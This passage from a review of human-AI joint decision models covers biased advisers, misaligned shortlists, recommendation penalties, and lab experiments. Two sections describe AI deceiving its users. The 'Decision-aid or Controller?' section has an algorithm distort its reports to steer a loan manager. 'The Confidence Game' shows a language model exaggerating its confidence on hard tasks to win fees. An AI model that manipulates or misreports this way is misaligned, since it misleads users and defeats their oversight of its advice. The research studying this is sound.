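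Everyone in this model agrees on the costs of errors, so strictly it concerns different beliefs rather than different objectives. But either difference can change an adviser's reports in the same way, because the adviser's threshold depends only on the ratio c_FA(1 − q)/(c_miss · q). An adviser who knows that 30 per cent are ill but counts a miss as 1.53 times as bad as a false alarm makes exactly the same reports as the adviser with the mistaken belief. A moderately cautious doctor can therefore be a better adviser than one who shares the decider's objective. The two differences aren't equivalent for the decider, because its belief also affects how it interprets the reports.

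### Whether people have the right bias

The best advisers give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little, as people do in prospect theory. Seo and colleagues fitted a two-parameter version of Prelec's curve to the advisers' best beliefs. With two advisers and equal costs, using the fitted curve raised the decider's error rate by at most 0.15 percentage points, from a best possible rate of about 20.5 per cent. The researchers suggest that human irrationality "might be well-suited to group decision making" of this kind.

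This shows that some curve in Prelec's family fits, but not that people's actual curves do. Under Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, people weight a 30 per cent probability as if it were 32 or 33 per cent, less than a third of the way to the best belief. The original Prelec curve crosses the line w(p) = p at 37 per cent, while the best beliefs in the model cross it at 50 per cent when the costs are equal. A person with the original curve would therefore underweight a 45 per cent probability, which the best adviser would overweight.

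The best bias also depends on the size of the group. As the number of advisers grows, the best belief for everyone, including the decider, approaches 50 per cent, however common the illness is. In a large group, the decider no longer benefits from believing something different from its advisers. The reports then carry so much information that the starting belief hardly matters, and each additional adviser eventually cuts the error rate by about 8 per cent.

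Seo and colleagues propose that an organiser could deliberately misinform the group, for example by giving its members biased training data. In a small group, the organiser would need to know the true share of ill patients to choose falsehoods that help. An organiser who knew this could instead tell the advisers to report "ill" above a reading of 0.92 and tell the decider about this rule. This would be honest and give the error rate of 19.1 per cent.

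### Decisions made in sequence

*Beliefs in Decision-Making Cascades* (Seo, Raman and colleagues, 2018) studies a chain in which each member sees the earlier decisions, takes a private reading and decides. Only the last decision counts. With two members and a true probability of 30 per cent, the error rate is 22.1 per cent if both know this probability. It falls to 21.9 per cent if the first believes it is 38 per cent and the second believes it is 23 per cent. The pair beats either member alone in both cases, since someone working alone has an error rate of 25.3 per cent, but the false beliefs remove only about 1 per cent of the pair's errors.

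The pattern changes when the second member has much better information. Seo and colleagues compared fitted Prelec beliefs, which resemble human probability weighting, with true beliefs across the whole range of probabilities. When the first member's readings were slightly less noisy than the second's, the Prelec beliefs were at most 0.09 percentage points worse than the best beliefs, while true beliefs were up to 0.39 points worse. When the second member's readings had a quarter of the variance of the first's, the Prelec beliefs were up to 1.87 points worse and true beliefs up to 0.60, so human-like weighting would do more harm than good in that situation.

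Seo and colleagues conclude from this, surprisingly, that an AI system with less noise than the person should advise and let the person decide, while one with more noise should take the person's advice and decide itself. Their argument is about which arrangement suits Prelec-style weighting, and the differences are below two percentage points, so accountability or the cost of a doctor's time could easily matter more.

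They also found that a group may fail to choose the right members. Suppose the second member has the best belief for that position and can choose between an adviser with the most useful bias and one who knows the truth. If all readings are equally noisy, the second member always chooses the less useful adviser, because it judges both advisers by its own incorrect belief.

### An algorithm that makes a shortlist

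Navigation apps and streaming services often show a few options and leave the choice to the user. Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023), in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, modelled this arrangement for a person and an algorithm with the same goal. The algorithm ranks all the options and shows its top few, and the person picks whichever of those they rank highest.

The person and the algorithm both make errors when they rank the options. In the Mallows model, which Donahue and colleagues use for their proofs, the probability of a ranking is proportional to exp(−φd), where d is the number of pairs in the wrong order and φ measures accuracy. With three options and φ = 1, the person and the algorithm each put the best option first 66.5 per cent of the time. If the algorithm shortlists its top two and the person chooses between them, they get the best option 69.3 per cent of the time. Donahue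 and colleagues proved that a shortlist of two always beats either party alone when the parties are equally accurate and make their errors independently.

The gain disappears quickly if the algorithm is better than the person. In this example, the pair stops beating the algorithm once the algorithm alone is right more than about 70.4 per cent of the time, because the person then wrongly overrules it too often. A more accurate person gains from a less accurate algorithm over a wider range.

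The benefit also depends on how independent the person's judgment is of the algorithm's. Donahue and colleagues proved that the pair always does worse than the algorithm alone if the person treats the algorithm's order as the truth and only adds errors to it. If the person anchors less on that order, a short list can still help.

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tested shortlists on 1,600 people who played a game about containing a forest fire. At each step, an AI agent scored the burning squares, and the player chose one to put out from those that scored close to the best. With the cutoff that worked best, players did 29.65 per cent better than people without help and 2.31 per cent better than the AI agent alone. The joint decisions therefore beat either alone, although the researchers chose the cutoff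 from the same games in which they measured the lead. The players and the AI agent were both trying to save trees, so the gain did not come from different objectives.

### When a misaligned shortlist is better

*Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to algorithms whose preferences differ from the user's. In the opening example, Alice chooses among three routes, of which only A is any use to her. B looks so similar to A that, choosing alone, she picks it by mistake 10 per cent of the time. She never mistakes C for A, so if a navigation app shows her only A and C, she always chooses A.

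An app that shared Alice's ranking of A, then B, then C would have shown her A and B, and she would still have been wrong 10 per cent of the time. The better app ranks C above B, contrary to her preferences. This disagreement does her no harm because she doesn't want B or C, and it removes B, the option that tempts her.

The example doesn't settle whether the pair beats the app. If the app puts A first, it would also be right every time alone, so the pair only ties with it and fails the strict test. If the app puts C first, it would always be wrong alone, so the pair passes. Song and colleagues don't make this comparison. They argue that the algorithm's performance alone is not well defined in their setting, because no ranking is objectively correct and the algorithm's value depends on what each user wants.

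The comparison is possible when only Alice's favourite has any value to her. The following figures, which are not in the paper, apply its model to three routes, with Alice and the algorithm both making errors at φ = 1.

| Algorithm's underlying ranking | Alice gets route A |
|---|---|
| No algorithm | 66.5% |
| A, B, C (the same as Alice's) | 69.3% |
| A, C, B | 74.0% |
| C, A, B | 62.7% |
| B, A, C | 56.2% |
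| C, B, A | 27.2% |
| B, C, A | 25.5% |

Song and colleagues' first theorem explains the order of these results. It compares two algorithms that differ only in how they order two options. The second puts the option Alice likes less ahead of the one she likes more. With the second algorithm, Alice chooses the demoted option less often and every other option at least as often. The swap therefore helps her if both options are equally worthless to her, and harms her if the demoted option is her favourite.

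In the proof, swapping B and C makes the algorithm show A to Alice with C more often and with B less often. C is a weaker rival than B, so Alice picks A more reliably.

Their second theorem applies the first repeatedly. If only Alice's favourite has value, the best algorithm puts it first and lists everything else in the reverse of her order. The worst algorithm lists the other options in her order and puts her favourite last. An algorithm that disagrees with Alice about the bottom of the list is therefore useful, but it does great harm if it disagrees about the top.

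In the three-route example, the misaligned algorithm that ranks the routes A, C, B passes the full test. Alone, it puts A first only 66.5 per cent of the time, compared with 74.0 per cent for the pair. It has to be right about 79 per cent of the time alone before it outperforms the pair, compared with about 70 per cent for an aligned algorithm, so combining it with Alice remains useful for longer as algorithms improve.

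Part of this benefit comes from a difference in skill. In the Mallows model, an algorithm is less likely to confuse two options that are further apart in its own ranking. The misaligned algorithm therefore puts A ahead of B 84 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the aligned one, so it is better at the comparison Alice finds hardest. Even perfectly combining Alice's noisy ranking with the aligned algorithm's would identify A only 69.3 per cent of the time. The extra 4.7 points gained with the misaligned algorithm depend on it making different mistakes. Its designers could demote Alice's runner-up only if they knew which option that was.

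### When misalignment does harm

Few people care only about their favourite. If B is worth something to Alice, hiding it has a downside, because she will sometimes end up with C. In the three-route example with C worth nothing, the misaligned algorithm is better only if B is worth less than about 42 per cent of what A is worth. If she is choosing among two good restaurants and a bad one, she should prefer an algorithm that shares her tastes.

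Song and colleagues find that a swap tends to hurt when both swapped options are nearly as good as the favourite, or when the person is very inaccurate. Someone who chooses almost at random from the shortlist is no better at rejecting C than at rejecting B, so they gain nothing from the weaker rival and may end up with a worse option. A swap is most likely to help a reasonably accurate person who values one option far more than the two swapped ones and ranks one of those two clearly above the other.

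In their simulations with four options, the best algorithm again depends on the options' values. When all the options are worth about the same, the choice of algorithm hardly matters. When values are moderately unequal, the aligned algorithm is best. The algorithm that reverses the order of the options below the favourite is best only when the favourite is worth far more than the rest.

### One algorithm for many users

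An app usually serves people with different tastes, so it can't be aligned with all of them. Song and colleagues consider two goals for its designers. One is total welfare, the average benefit across all users. The other is uplift, which requires every type of user to do better with the algorithm than without it.

Uplift is a weaker standard than complementarity in that it compares the pair only with the unaided person, not with the algorithm alone. A hospital model could therefore achieve uplift for every doctor and still be more accurate alone than with any of them. But uplift is stricter in another way, because it fails if even one group of users is worse off.

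Total welfare and uplift can conflict. If 99 per cent of users want one thing and 1 per cent want the opposite, an algorithm that maximises total welfare will serve the majority and may leave the minority worse off than if they had chosen alone. In one simulation, most users had the same ranking of six options, and the others ranked the top three differently. The highest average welfare was 0.989 on a scale where a favourite option is worth 1. Requiring uplift lowered that maximum to 0.954.

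Some randomness can help to achieve uplift. Suppose there are three types of user, each with a different favourite, and the algorithm shows two options. If it always shows the same two, one type never sees its favourite. If it instead varies the list so that each favourite appears at least one time in eight, and users who see theirs pick it at least half the time, every type succeeds at least 6.25 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent when choosing at random from 20 options. By contrast, Song and colleagues proved that an algorithm with the best ranking for total welfare should not use randomness. They also proved that finding that ranking, or determining whether uplift is possible, is computationally hard in general.

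They tested the conflict on about 5,000 people's sushi rankings, using five kinds of sushi and menus of three items. Tastes varied widely, and only 126 people shared the most common ranking. One menu maximised total welfare, another maximised the number of people who benefited, and a third followed the most common ranking. The first left many more people without a benefit than the other two at most levels of accuracy. The third did fairly well on both goals.

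As people became more accurate, each menu eventually benefited a smaller share of them. This must happen because someone who never makes a mistake would choose their favourite from the full list, and a shorter one could only make them worse off.

The only real data in this test are people's sushi rankings. Song and colleagues simulated the errors people would make and assigned each kind of sushi a value based on its rank. They assumed that people had reported their tastes perfectly, because they couldn't use the data to tell an unusual taste from a mistake. The test shows that a shared menu can help some users while making others worse off. It doesn't test whether a real person chooses better from a misaligned shortlist than from an aligned one.

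### Lost information and tempting errors

The biased advisers help because a yes-or-no report leaves out information, and reports made with a different threshold leave out less of what the decider needs. The misaligned shortlist helps because the person confuses certain options and the algorithm removes one of them. An organisation could often address either problem directly, by asking advisers for a probability instead of a yes or no, or by showing Alice the expected travel times of the two routes so that she can tell them apart.

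The two kinds of model also differ in what the person deciding must believe and can choose. In Seo and colleagues' model, the decider can overrule the advisers but has to hold a suitable belief about them. Song and colleagues' user needs no view of the algorithm but can't choose anything outside the shortlist. The restriction is needed because Alice would again be tempted to choose B if she could open the full list.

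This restriction also keeps Alice from ignoring the algorithm's advice, as distrustful people do in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*. But if an app kept hiding her second choice, she might stop using it, and neither Song and colleagues nor Seo and colleagues allow for a loss of trust. Both also assume that nobody misrepresents their views to influence the final decision.

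## Models in which different objectives cause conflict

Biased advisers and misaligned shortlists can improve a decision, but a difference in objectives can also leave a pair worse off than its better member. This risk arises when one party advises and the other makes the final decision. But advice can't raise the expected loss if the decider is trying to minimise the overall objective, F, and interprets the advice correctly, because the decider could always ignore it.

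### When advice cannot hurt

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, use this case as a benchmark. Let H be what the person knows and A the AI's signal. The marginal value of the signal is the improvement that a perfect user would get from it:

v(A | H) = lowest expected loss using H − lowest expected loss using H and A

The gain from using both sources is never negative, and it can be large even when each source is nearly useless alone. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease. A doctor and a model each flag 70 per cent of ill people and 1 per cent of healthy ones, and their errors are independent. One flag raises the chance of disease to only 6.5 per cent, which may be too low to justify treatment, but two flags raise it to 83 per cent.

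Real people may use a signal badly. For squared error and similar losses, the actual benefit of advice is

loss without advice − loss with advice = v(A | H) − E[L(δ*, δ̂)]

where δ* is the best decision given both sources and δ̂ is the decision the person makes. The last term is the cost of misuse, and advice does harm when this cost exceeds the marginal value.

One form of misuse is correlation neglect, treating two sources as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence. A doctor who reads a blood test and then sees a model's estimate based on the same test may count the test twice. The table applies the paper's formulas to a doctor who averages 20 equally good pieces of evidence and has no prior expectation about the answer. Working alone, the doctor has an average squared error of 5.0. In each row, the doctor has 80 per cent of the model's evidence and sees the model's estimate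 but not the rest of its evidence.

| Evidence the model uses | Model alone | Doctor who uses the model correctly | Doctor who double-counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pieces, 8 shared | 10.0 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| 20 pieces, 16 shared | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 25 pieces, 20 shared | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

The weakest model makes the double-counting doctor slightly worse. The middle model produces complementarity, and double-counting does no harm there because the doctor's and the model's estimates are equally accurate and deserve equal weight anyway. The strongest model does better without the doctor. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues argue that the overlap stays roughly constant as models improve, as long as the models draw on the same pool of evidence. A hospital would then move down the table as its model improved, and the model would eventually do better alone unless doctors learned to use it better. In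 their analysis, when the overlap is very high, advising the doctor is not the best arrangement at any stage.

The doctor and the model always have the same objective, so the harm comes entirely from misreading the advice. Telling the doctor which evidence the model used might prevent this misreading, but it would not help if the doctor read the advice correctly and had a different objective from the hospital's.

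### A penalty for overruling the model

Loss aversion did not affect the doctor's choice in the infection example, but it can if the model's recommendation becomes the reference point. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a person who suffers an extra penalty for going against a recommendation and being wrong.

Let c_I be the cost of treating a healthy patient and c_II the cost of sending an infected one home. The hospital counts only these costs. The doctor adds Δ_II if the model recommended treatment and an infected patient went home, and Δ_I if the model recommended sending the patient home and the doctor treated a healthy one. The doctor then treats when the risk exceeds

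- c_I / (c_I + c_II) with no recommendation
- c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ_II) after a recommendation to treat
- (c_I + Δ_I) / (c_I + c_II + Δ_I) after a recommendation to send the patient home.

McLaughlin and Spiess derive the penalties from prospect theory. If the doctor compares each outcome with what would have happened under the recommendation, and losses count λ times as much as gains, then Δ_I = (λ − 1)c_I and Δ_II = (λ − 1)c_II. In the infection example, c_I is 6 and c_II is 94, because treating an infected patient would still have caused 6 units of harm. With Tversky and Kahneman's λ of 2.25, the treatment threshold falls from 6 per cent to 2.8 per cent after a recommendation to treat, and rises to 12.6 per cent after a recommendation to send the patient home. If the doctor puts the risk of infection at 5 per cent after taking the model's information into account, the patient gets treatment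 in the first case but not in the second.

The penalty can also come from institutions. A doctor who overrules a model and turns out to be wrong may face a lawsuit, and a judge who releases someone against a recommendation may face public anger. McLaughlin and Spiess expect these pressures to be lopsided, because nobody sees what a detained defendant would have done if released.

The extra caution can make advice worse than no advice. Suppose half of all patients are ill and both kinds of error are equally bad. The doctor's own diagnosis is right 80 per cent of the time and the model's 65 per cent, with independent errors. When they disagree, the model is right 32 per cent of the time. A doctor who shared the hospital's objective would overrule it every time and be wrong about 20 per cent of patients. With λ at 2.25, the doctor follows the model whenever it has more than a 31 per cent chance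 of being right. That includes every disagreement, so the error rate rises to 35 per cent.

If the model were right only 60 per cent of the time, it would be right in 27 per cent of its disagreements with the doctor, and the doctor would overrule it. Improving the model's accuracy from 60 to 65 per cent therefore raises the pair's error rate from 20 to 35 per cent.

The harm in the doctor example depends on the model being much less accurate than the doctor. In an example from the paper, each party sees one number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the outcome is bad if the two numbers add up to at least 1. If all errors count equally, either party alone is wrong 25 per cent of the time. A yes-or-no recommendation lowers the person's error rate to 12.5 per cent without penalties and to 14.3 per cent with λ at 2.25. Even with the penalties, the pair makes fewer errors than either party alone.

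McLaughlin and Spiess propose three remedies:

- **Recommend the distorting option less often.** If doctors are afraid to overrule a recommendation to treat, the model should recommend treatment in fewer cases. The proof covers small penalties and requires the two parties' information to be independent once the shared facts are known.
- **Let the model answer "don't know".** If this answer carries no penalty, some policy does at least as well as the better party alone. The guarantee allows a tie, so it falls short of complementarity.
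- **Withhold risk scores near the threshold.** These scores say least about what to do, and hiding them leaves the doctor free to use private information.

In the example with 80 and 65 per cent accuracy, withholding the model's recommendation would bring the error rate back to 20 per cent. All three remedies assume that the hospital and the doctor agree on how bad each kind of error is in itself. McLaughlin and Spiess note that if they disagree, pressure to follow the model may improve decisions by the hospital's standards.

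### An algorithm that steers the person

An algorithm's designers could also exploit the way a person responds to advice. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, study an algorithm that chooses its reports to control the final decision. It knows everything the person knows, and more. The person turns a report n into a decision y:

y = δn^γ / (δn^γ + (1 − n)^γ)

The parameter γ produces an inverted S-shaped curve when it is below 1, and δ raises or lowers the weight the person gives to every probability. A loan manager might have a γ of 0.5 and a δ of 1. If an applicant has an 80 per cent chance of repaying and the algorithm reports this truthfully, the manager acts as if the chance were 67 per cent. An algorithm that has learned the manager's curve can report 94 per cent instead, so that the manager acts as if the chance were 80 per cent.

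Steering works for a given applicant if some report would lead the manager to the decision that best serves the algorithm's objective, and fails otherwise. The algorithm can learn the curve from a period of truthful reporting if the curve's general form is known and the records are varied enough. In particular, the records should include applicants who look the same to the manager but received different reports.

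Even perfect steering cannot produce complementarity here, because the algorithm already has all the manager's information and the pair can at best match the algorithm alone. Whether steering helps the manager depends on whether probability weighting is a mistake or a preference, which is unsettled. If it is a mistake, the false report corrects for it. If the manager wants to be cautious, the report overrides that preference while leaving the manager responsible for the loan. Xu and Dean call this danger "accountability laundering".

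A manager who notices the manipulation can undo it. Suppose γ is 1 and the manager deliberately doubles every applicant's odds. For an applicant with even odds, the algorithm reports odds of 1 to 2, which the manager doubles back to even. Once the manager works this out and doubles the reported odds twice, the algorithm has to report 1 to 4, and in the next round 1 to 8. Eventually the algorithm reports odds close to zero for almost every applicant, so the manager learns hardly anything from the reports.

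If the algorithm and the manager each account for the other's strategy from the start, the algorithm can credibly report only a range. Suppose the best number under the algorithm's objective is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the manager always prefers a number 0.1 higher. The algorithm can then credibly report at most whether its best number is above or below 0.7. The manager chooses 0.95 if it is above and 0.45 if it is below. The average squared error, measured from the algorithm's best number, is 0.041, compared with 0.093 if the algorithm gives no advice.

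A truthful algorithm would do better than either. The manager would add 0.1 to each report, for an error of about 0.01. The algorithm's ability to manipulate harms its own objective because the manager cannot trust a precise report. As the two objectives move further apart, the ranges get wider, until the algorithm can convey nothing. Designers who could bind themselves to truthful reporting would avoid this loss.

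Xu and Dean do not model private information that the manager may have. They suggest that an algorithm could prompt the manager for it, or try to correct only the manager's bias, but they expect the bias and the information to be hard to separate.

### Removing the human or withholding the algorithm

*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) adds private information. An organisation first decides how informative to make its model. After seeing the model's result for a case, the organisation either acts on that result or passes the case to a person who has more information. Both sides understand the probabilities perfectly, so any harm comes from the difference between their objectives.

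Xu calls the range between the two parties' thresholds the disagreement interval. In the infection example, it runs from the doctor's threshold of 2 per cent to the hospital's of 6 per cent. Xu proved that, when the examination has two possible results, passing a patient to the doctor strictly helps the hospital if and only if one result would put the risk below the interval and the other above it. In that case, the doctor makes the decision the hospital would have made with the same information.

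The following example applies this model to the infection, which 5 per cent of patients have. The doctor's examination is positive for 85 per cent of infected patients and 22 per cent of healthy ones. The model assigns a 12 per cent risk of infection to a third of patients and a 1.5 per cent risk to the rest. F is the average harm per patient.

| Arrangement | Average harm |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 3.00 |
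| Doctor alone | 2.26 |
| Model advises, and a doctor with the hospital's threshold decides | 2.19 |
| Model advises, and a doctor who treats above 2 per cent decides | 3.07 |

Without the model, a positive examination raises the risk from 5 to 17 per cent, and a negative one lowers it to 1 per cent. The doctor's low threshold makes no difference, because both results fall outside the disagreement interval. With the model, a high-risk patient whose examination is negative has a 2.6 per cent risk, and a low-risk patient whose examination is positive has a 5.6 per cent risk. The doctor treats both, although the hospital would send both home. The pair does worse than either party alone, even though the doctor interprets everything correctly.

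The hospital can do slightly better by removing the doctor from the low-risk cases. At a risk of 1.5 per cent, a doctor who could not examine the patients would send them all home, as the hospital wants. A doctor who can examine them treats some, which raises the average harm in this group from 1.50 to 1.60. A better-informed doctor can therefore be worse for the hospital. This problem would disappear if the examination were accurate enough for a positive result to push the risk above 6 per cent.

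Withholding the model altogether does much better, reducing average harm to 2.26. Xu proved that cases of both kinds exist whenever the two thresholds differ and no examination result is conclusive, but the proof doesn't show how common they are.

Xu's main remedy is a model designed to be as informative as possible about one kind of patient and vague about the other. In the example, it would give the same flag to every high-risk patient and about 15 per cent of the low-risk ones. A flagged patient would then have a risk of 9.6 per cent, and a negative examination would lower it to 2 per cent, just low enough for the doctor to send the patient home. If the hospital sends the unflagged patients home itself, average harm falls to 2.20, almost as low as with a doctor who shares the hospital's threshold.

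To design such a model, the hospital must know the doctor's threshold and how accurate the examination is. The doctor must also know that the flag is deliberately imprecise and still trust it. Xu suggests testing whether users would detect a model like this and stop relying on it. A hospital that is confident its threshold is right could avoid the problem by persuading the doctor to adopt it.

Xu applies the results to rules that require human oversight, such as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, and treats such a rule as a requirement to pass every case to a person. Under that reading, the hospital in the example could not send low-risk patients home without involving the doctor. Xu also suggests that conflicting objectives may explain why human-machine teams so often disappoint. Correlation neglect could also cause this, so one cannot tell from poor results alone which is responsible.

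### AI agents that exaggerate their confidence

In the models of steering and persuasion, the algorithm serves an organisation that wants good decisions, but a commercial AI agent may also benefit from getting more work. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) examines a user who can do a task alone or pay an agent to try it. The agent knows its chance of success and reports high or low confidence. It receives its fee even if it fails.

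Let r be the value of a finished task, e the effort of doing it alone and c the agent's fee. The user should delegate if the agent's chance of success is above

1 − (e − c)/r.

If the task is worth 10, the effort costs 5 and the fee is 1, the agent needs at least a 60 per cent chance of success for delegation to benefit the user. The user would like to delegate only tasks that meet this threshold, while an agent that cares only about fees gains most by taking every task.

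The game has two rounds, and the user doesn't know at first whether the agent is honest or how able it is. Arghal and colleagues proved that honest reporting by every agent can't be a stable outcome. If the user believed all reports, they would attribute a failure after a high report to bad luck, so a dishonest agent could exaggerate without damaging its reputation.

Once the user is suspicious, a failure can cost the agent future work. Suppose one failure would lose it the user's trust, and let δ be the weight it places on the current fee as opposed to the next one. It will exaggerate on every hard task if

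δ/(1 − δ) > 1 − (chance of success on a hard task).

If that chance is 15 per cent, this happens once δ passes 0.46. A more patient agent still exaggerates on some hard tasks, and further patience doesn't lower the rate. An agent whose reputation could survive a failure exaggerates on every hard task. Agents may sometimes hide their confidence instead, but only if the user thinks fewer than half of agents are honest.

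Arghal and colleagues then gave the agent's role to a language model and told the model its true chance of success on each task. They tested 100 combinations of reputation and patience. The model reported high confidence on 98 per cent of easy tasks and 56 per cent of hard ones. Because it had been given the true odds, the false reports did not come from misjudging its chances.

The model exaggerated on about 72 per cent of hard tasks, while the theory predicts exaggeration on all of them. It seemed to underestimate how likely the user was to delegate. After a high report the user was certain to delegate, but the model's estimate of that chance was 68 per cent on average.

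The effect persisted with real mathematics questions, where the model had to estimate its own chances. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 10 percentage points outside the game and 19 points inside it. Its confidence was also a poorer guide to which answers were right inside the game. When it was at least 90 per cent confident, it was right 87 per cent of the time outside the game and 74 per cent of the time inside it.

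Arghal and colleagues calculated that a user who takes the agent's reports at face value loses 68 per cent of the gain that an honest agent would have provided. A user who knows how the agent exaggerates can recover only 29 per cent of that loss, because the agent gives the same high report for both easy and hard tasks and even a sceptical user cannot tell them apart. If all agents are strategic and fewer than 64 per cent of them are able, the trusting user would be better off without an agent.

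Better calibration (matching confidence to accuracy) would not solve this, because the model misreported even when it had the correct odds. Paying the agent only for success would not be enough either, since a 15 per cent chance of a fee is still better than none. The agent would need to lose something when it fails. Arghal and colleagues tested a language model in a game that rewarded it for getting work, with a calculated rule in place of a human user. The results are evidence of how the model responds to such an incentive, but they do not show how often deployed agents face one.

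### Seven games between simulated people and AI agents

Sometimes each party pursues its own payoff instead of sharing a decision. Waldner and colleagues simulated this in seven two-player games. Their AI agents learned by trial and error which action earned the most on average. "Learning humans" also learned by trial and error but chose according to prospect theory. "Aware humans" knew all the payoffs and picked the action that would serve them best if the opponent made its best reply.

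Each match ran for 50,000 steps. The learning players either had no memory of earlier rounds or remembered the last two. Waldner and colleagues also varied the reference point, which followed the simulated human's own past payoffs, its expected payoffs or the opponent's past payoffs. The table shows how the AI agents fared against the learning humans.

| Game | Standard prediction | AI agent against learning human |
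|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma: each player gains by betraying the other | Both betray | Both betrayed |
| Matching Pennies: one player wants to match, the other to differ | Both choose at random, 50–50 | Play drifted away from 50–50 |
| Stag Hunt: cooperation pays most but is risky alone | Both cooperate, both play safe, or both mix | Mostly cooperation, with safe play or mixing under some reference points |
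| Battle of the Sexes: both want to meet but prefer different places | Both go to one player's favourite, or both mix | Without memory, the human mostly gave way; with memory, some pairs mixed |
| Chicken: the player who doesn't swerve wins, unless neither does | One swerves, or both mix | Mostly fixed choices without memory; more mixing with memory |
| Crawford's Counterexample: a game designed to break standard theory | Both mix 50–50, according to the paper | Both made fixed choices |
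| Ochs' game: Matching Pennies with one match worth four times as much | One player mixes 50–50, the other 20–80 | Several different mixtures |

Prospect theory had the clearest influence in Ochs' game, where it changed nearly half of the learning human's choices with two of the three reference points. In the other games, it changed at most about 10 per cent. It changed almost none in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because betrayal has the higher payoff whatever the opponent does.

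Differences in behaviour often had little effect on payoffs. In Matching Pennies with memory, rewards stayed almost even despite large departures from 50–50. In the detailed results without memory, the learning human earned more than the AI agent, but according to the paper's summary of the game, neither had a clear advantage. The paper is also inconsistent about Chicken. The learning human beat the AI agent under two reference points in the games without memory, but according to the summary, it struggled in those games. Battle of the Sexes is the only game in which the learning human was consistently at a disadvantage, and it never earned more than an opponent of a different type.

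Some departures from the predictions were unrelated to prospect theory. In Stag Hunt without memory, two AI agents always settled on the safe choice, while most pairs that included a simulated human cooperated. In Crawford's Counterexample, two AI agents also settled on fixed choices. Standard theory predicts this with the payoffs printed in the paper, because the first player's first action is better whatever the opponent does.

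The aware humans' results are also weak evidence about attitudes to risk. They won Battle of the Sexes against every learning opponent by insisting on their favourite place, and when two of them played Chicken, they crashed every time. They assumed they knew the opponent's reply, so they had no probabilities to weight, and prospect theory always values a higher payoff above a lower one. Near-ties aside, an expected-value maximiser using the same rule would have made the same choices.

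Waldner and colleagues conclude that it is unclear how prospect-theory preferences affect who wins. The human players were all simulated using Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates, so the games leave out the large differences between individuals.

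## Laboratory experiments on joint decisions

Waldner and colleagues simulated their human players. Experiments with live participants can test whether people behave as such models assume. To find out whether a difference in objectives improves a joint decision, an experimenter would have to establish the person's and the machine's objectives, then score the person alone, the machine alone and the pair on one overall objective, F. Researchers have mostly done only one of these steps. Some have measured how people treat risk around a machine, but not whether the pair decides better than either member alone. Others have scored the person, the machine and the pair on accuracy, but only when both members had the same goal.

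### Robots that expect people to be cautious

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, gave a robot a model of its human partner based on prospect theory. They compared this robot with one that modeled people as "noisily rational", meaning that people make random mistakes but are always most likely to choose the option with the highest expected reward.

The experiments began with an online survey of 30 people about a driving problem. A driver who is returning a rental car approaches a yellow light. Stopping means a fine for returning the car late, and running a red light means a $500 ticket. When the light had a 5 per cent chance of turning red, speeding up had the higher expected reward, but most people still chose to stop, whether they read the probability, saw a record of earlier cars or had no figure at all. A noisily rational model cannot describe people who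 usually choose the worse option; at best, it predicts an even split between the two options. The prospect-theory model predicted these choices significantly better. At a 95 per cent chance of a red light, where stopping was the better choice, the two models did equally well. People also chose the better option 93 per cent of the time when the expected rewards were far apart, so the prospect-theory model helps mainly when they are close.

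In the second task, a person and a robot arm stacked cups into a tower. A stable tower always earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood but collapsed 80 per cent of the time, for an average of 21. Ten people at Stanford practised ten times, then built one tower with each version of the robot. They chose the stable tower in 75 per cent of trials, and most of a separate group of 50 had also chosen it in an online version. The noisily rational robot predicted that people would choose the unstable tower, and it often reached for the cup its partner wanted. People finished significantly faster with the prospect-theory robot, and the arm travelled a shorter distance. Kwon and colleagues report the difference in distance as significant, but their test statistic gives a two-sided p-value just above the usual limit of 0.05.

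Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates would have misled the robot here. They weight a 20 per cent chance of winning as if it were 26 per cent, which makes the unstable tower the more attractive one. Kwon and colleagues instead fitted the theory to their own participants' choices. Those participants had learned the odds by watching towers collapse, and people who learn the odds from experience often give the less likely outcome too little weight.

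Neither the people nor the robot worked alone in the experiment, so it compares pairs with each other and does not test whether a pair does better than either member alone. It also measured speed and movement rather than points. The robot helped by predicting the person's caution and going along with it. If F had been the average number of points, going along with that caution would have lost the pair one point per tower.

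### Changing the confidence that people see

Xu and Dean's algorithm alters its reports to counteract the way a person distorts probabilities. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) had already tested a similar approach on real people in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants answered 32 two-choice questions in one of four tasks: dating a painting, naming the city in a photograph, spotting sarcasm in online comments, or guessing a person's income from census data. They marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale, and could then revise their response.

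Only about half of the responses changed after the advice. The researchers trained small neural networks on data from 246 people to predict when someone would respond to advice and by how much. They then used those predictions to choose α and β in a formula for the confidence to display:

log-odds shown = α × true log-odds + β

For example, if α and β are both 1, the display shows a confidence of 60 per cent as 80 per cent and one of 80 per cent as 92 per cent, but the recommended answer stays the same.

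For the main test, the researchers recruited 50 new people per task and randomly showed each either the true or the altered confidence. Accuracy improved more with the altered confidence in nearly all the tasks. In a repeat with British participants, the altered confidence raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. The improvement across both countries was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

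The earlier data also allow a comparison of all three parties on one objective, the percentage of correct answers. The last column is for people who saw the true confidence.

| Task | Person alone | Advice alone | Person with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7 | 90.1 | 75.5 |
| Cities | 70.7 | 87.5 | 77.1 |
| Sarcasm | 72.7 | 78.1 | 76.1 |
| Census | 70.1 | 78.1 | 73.6 |

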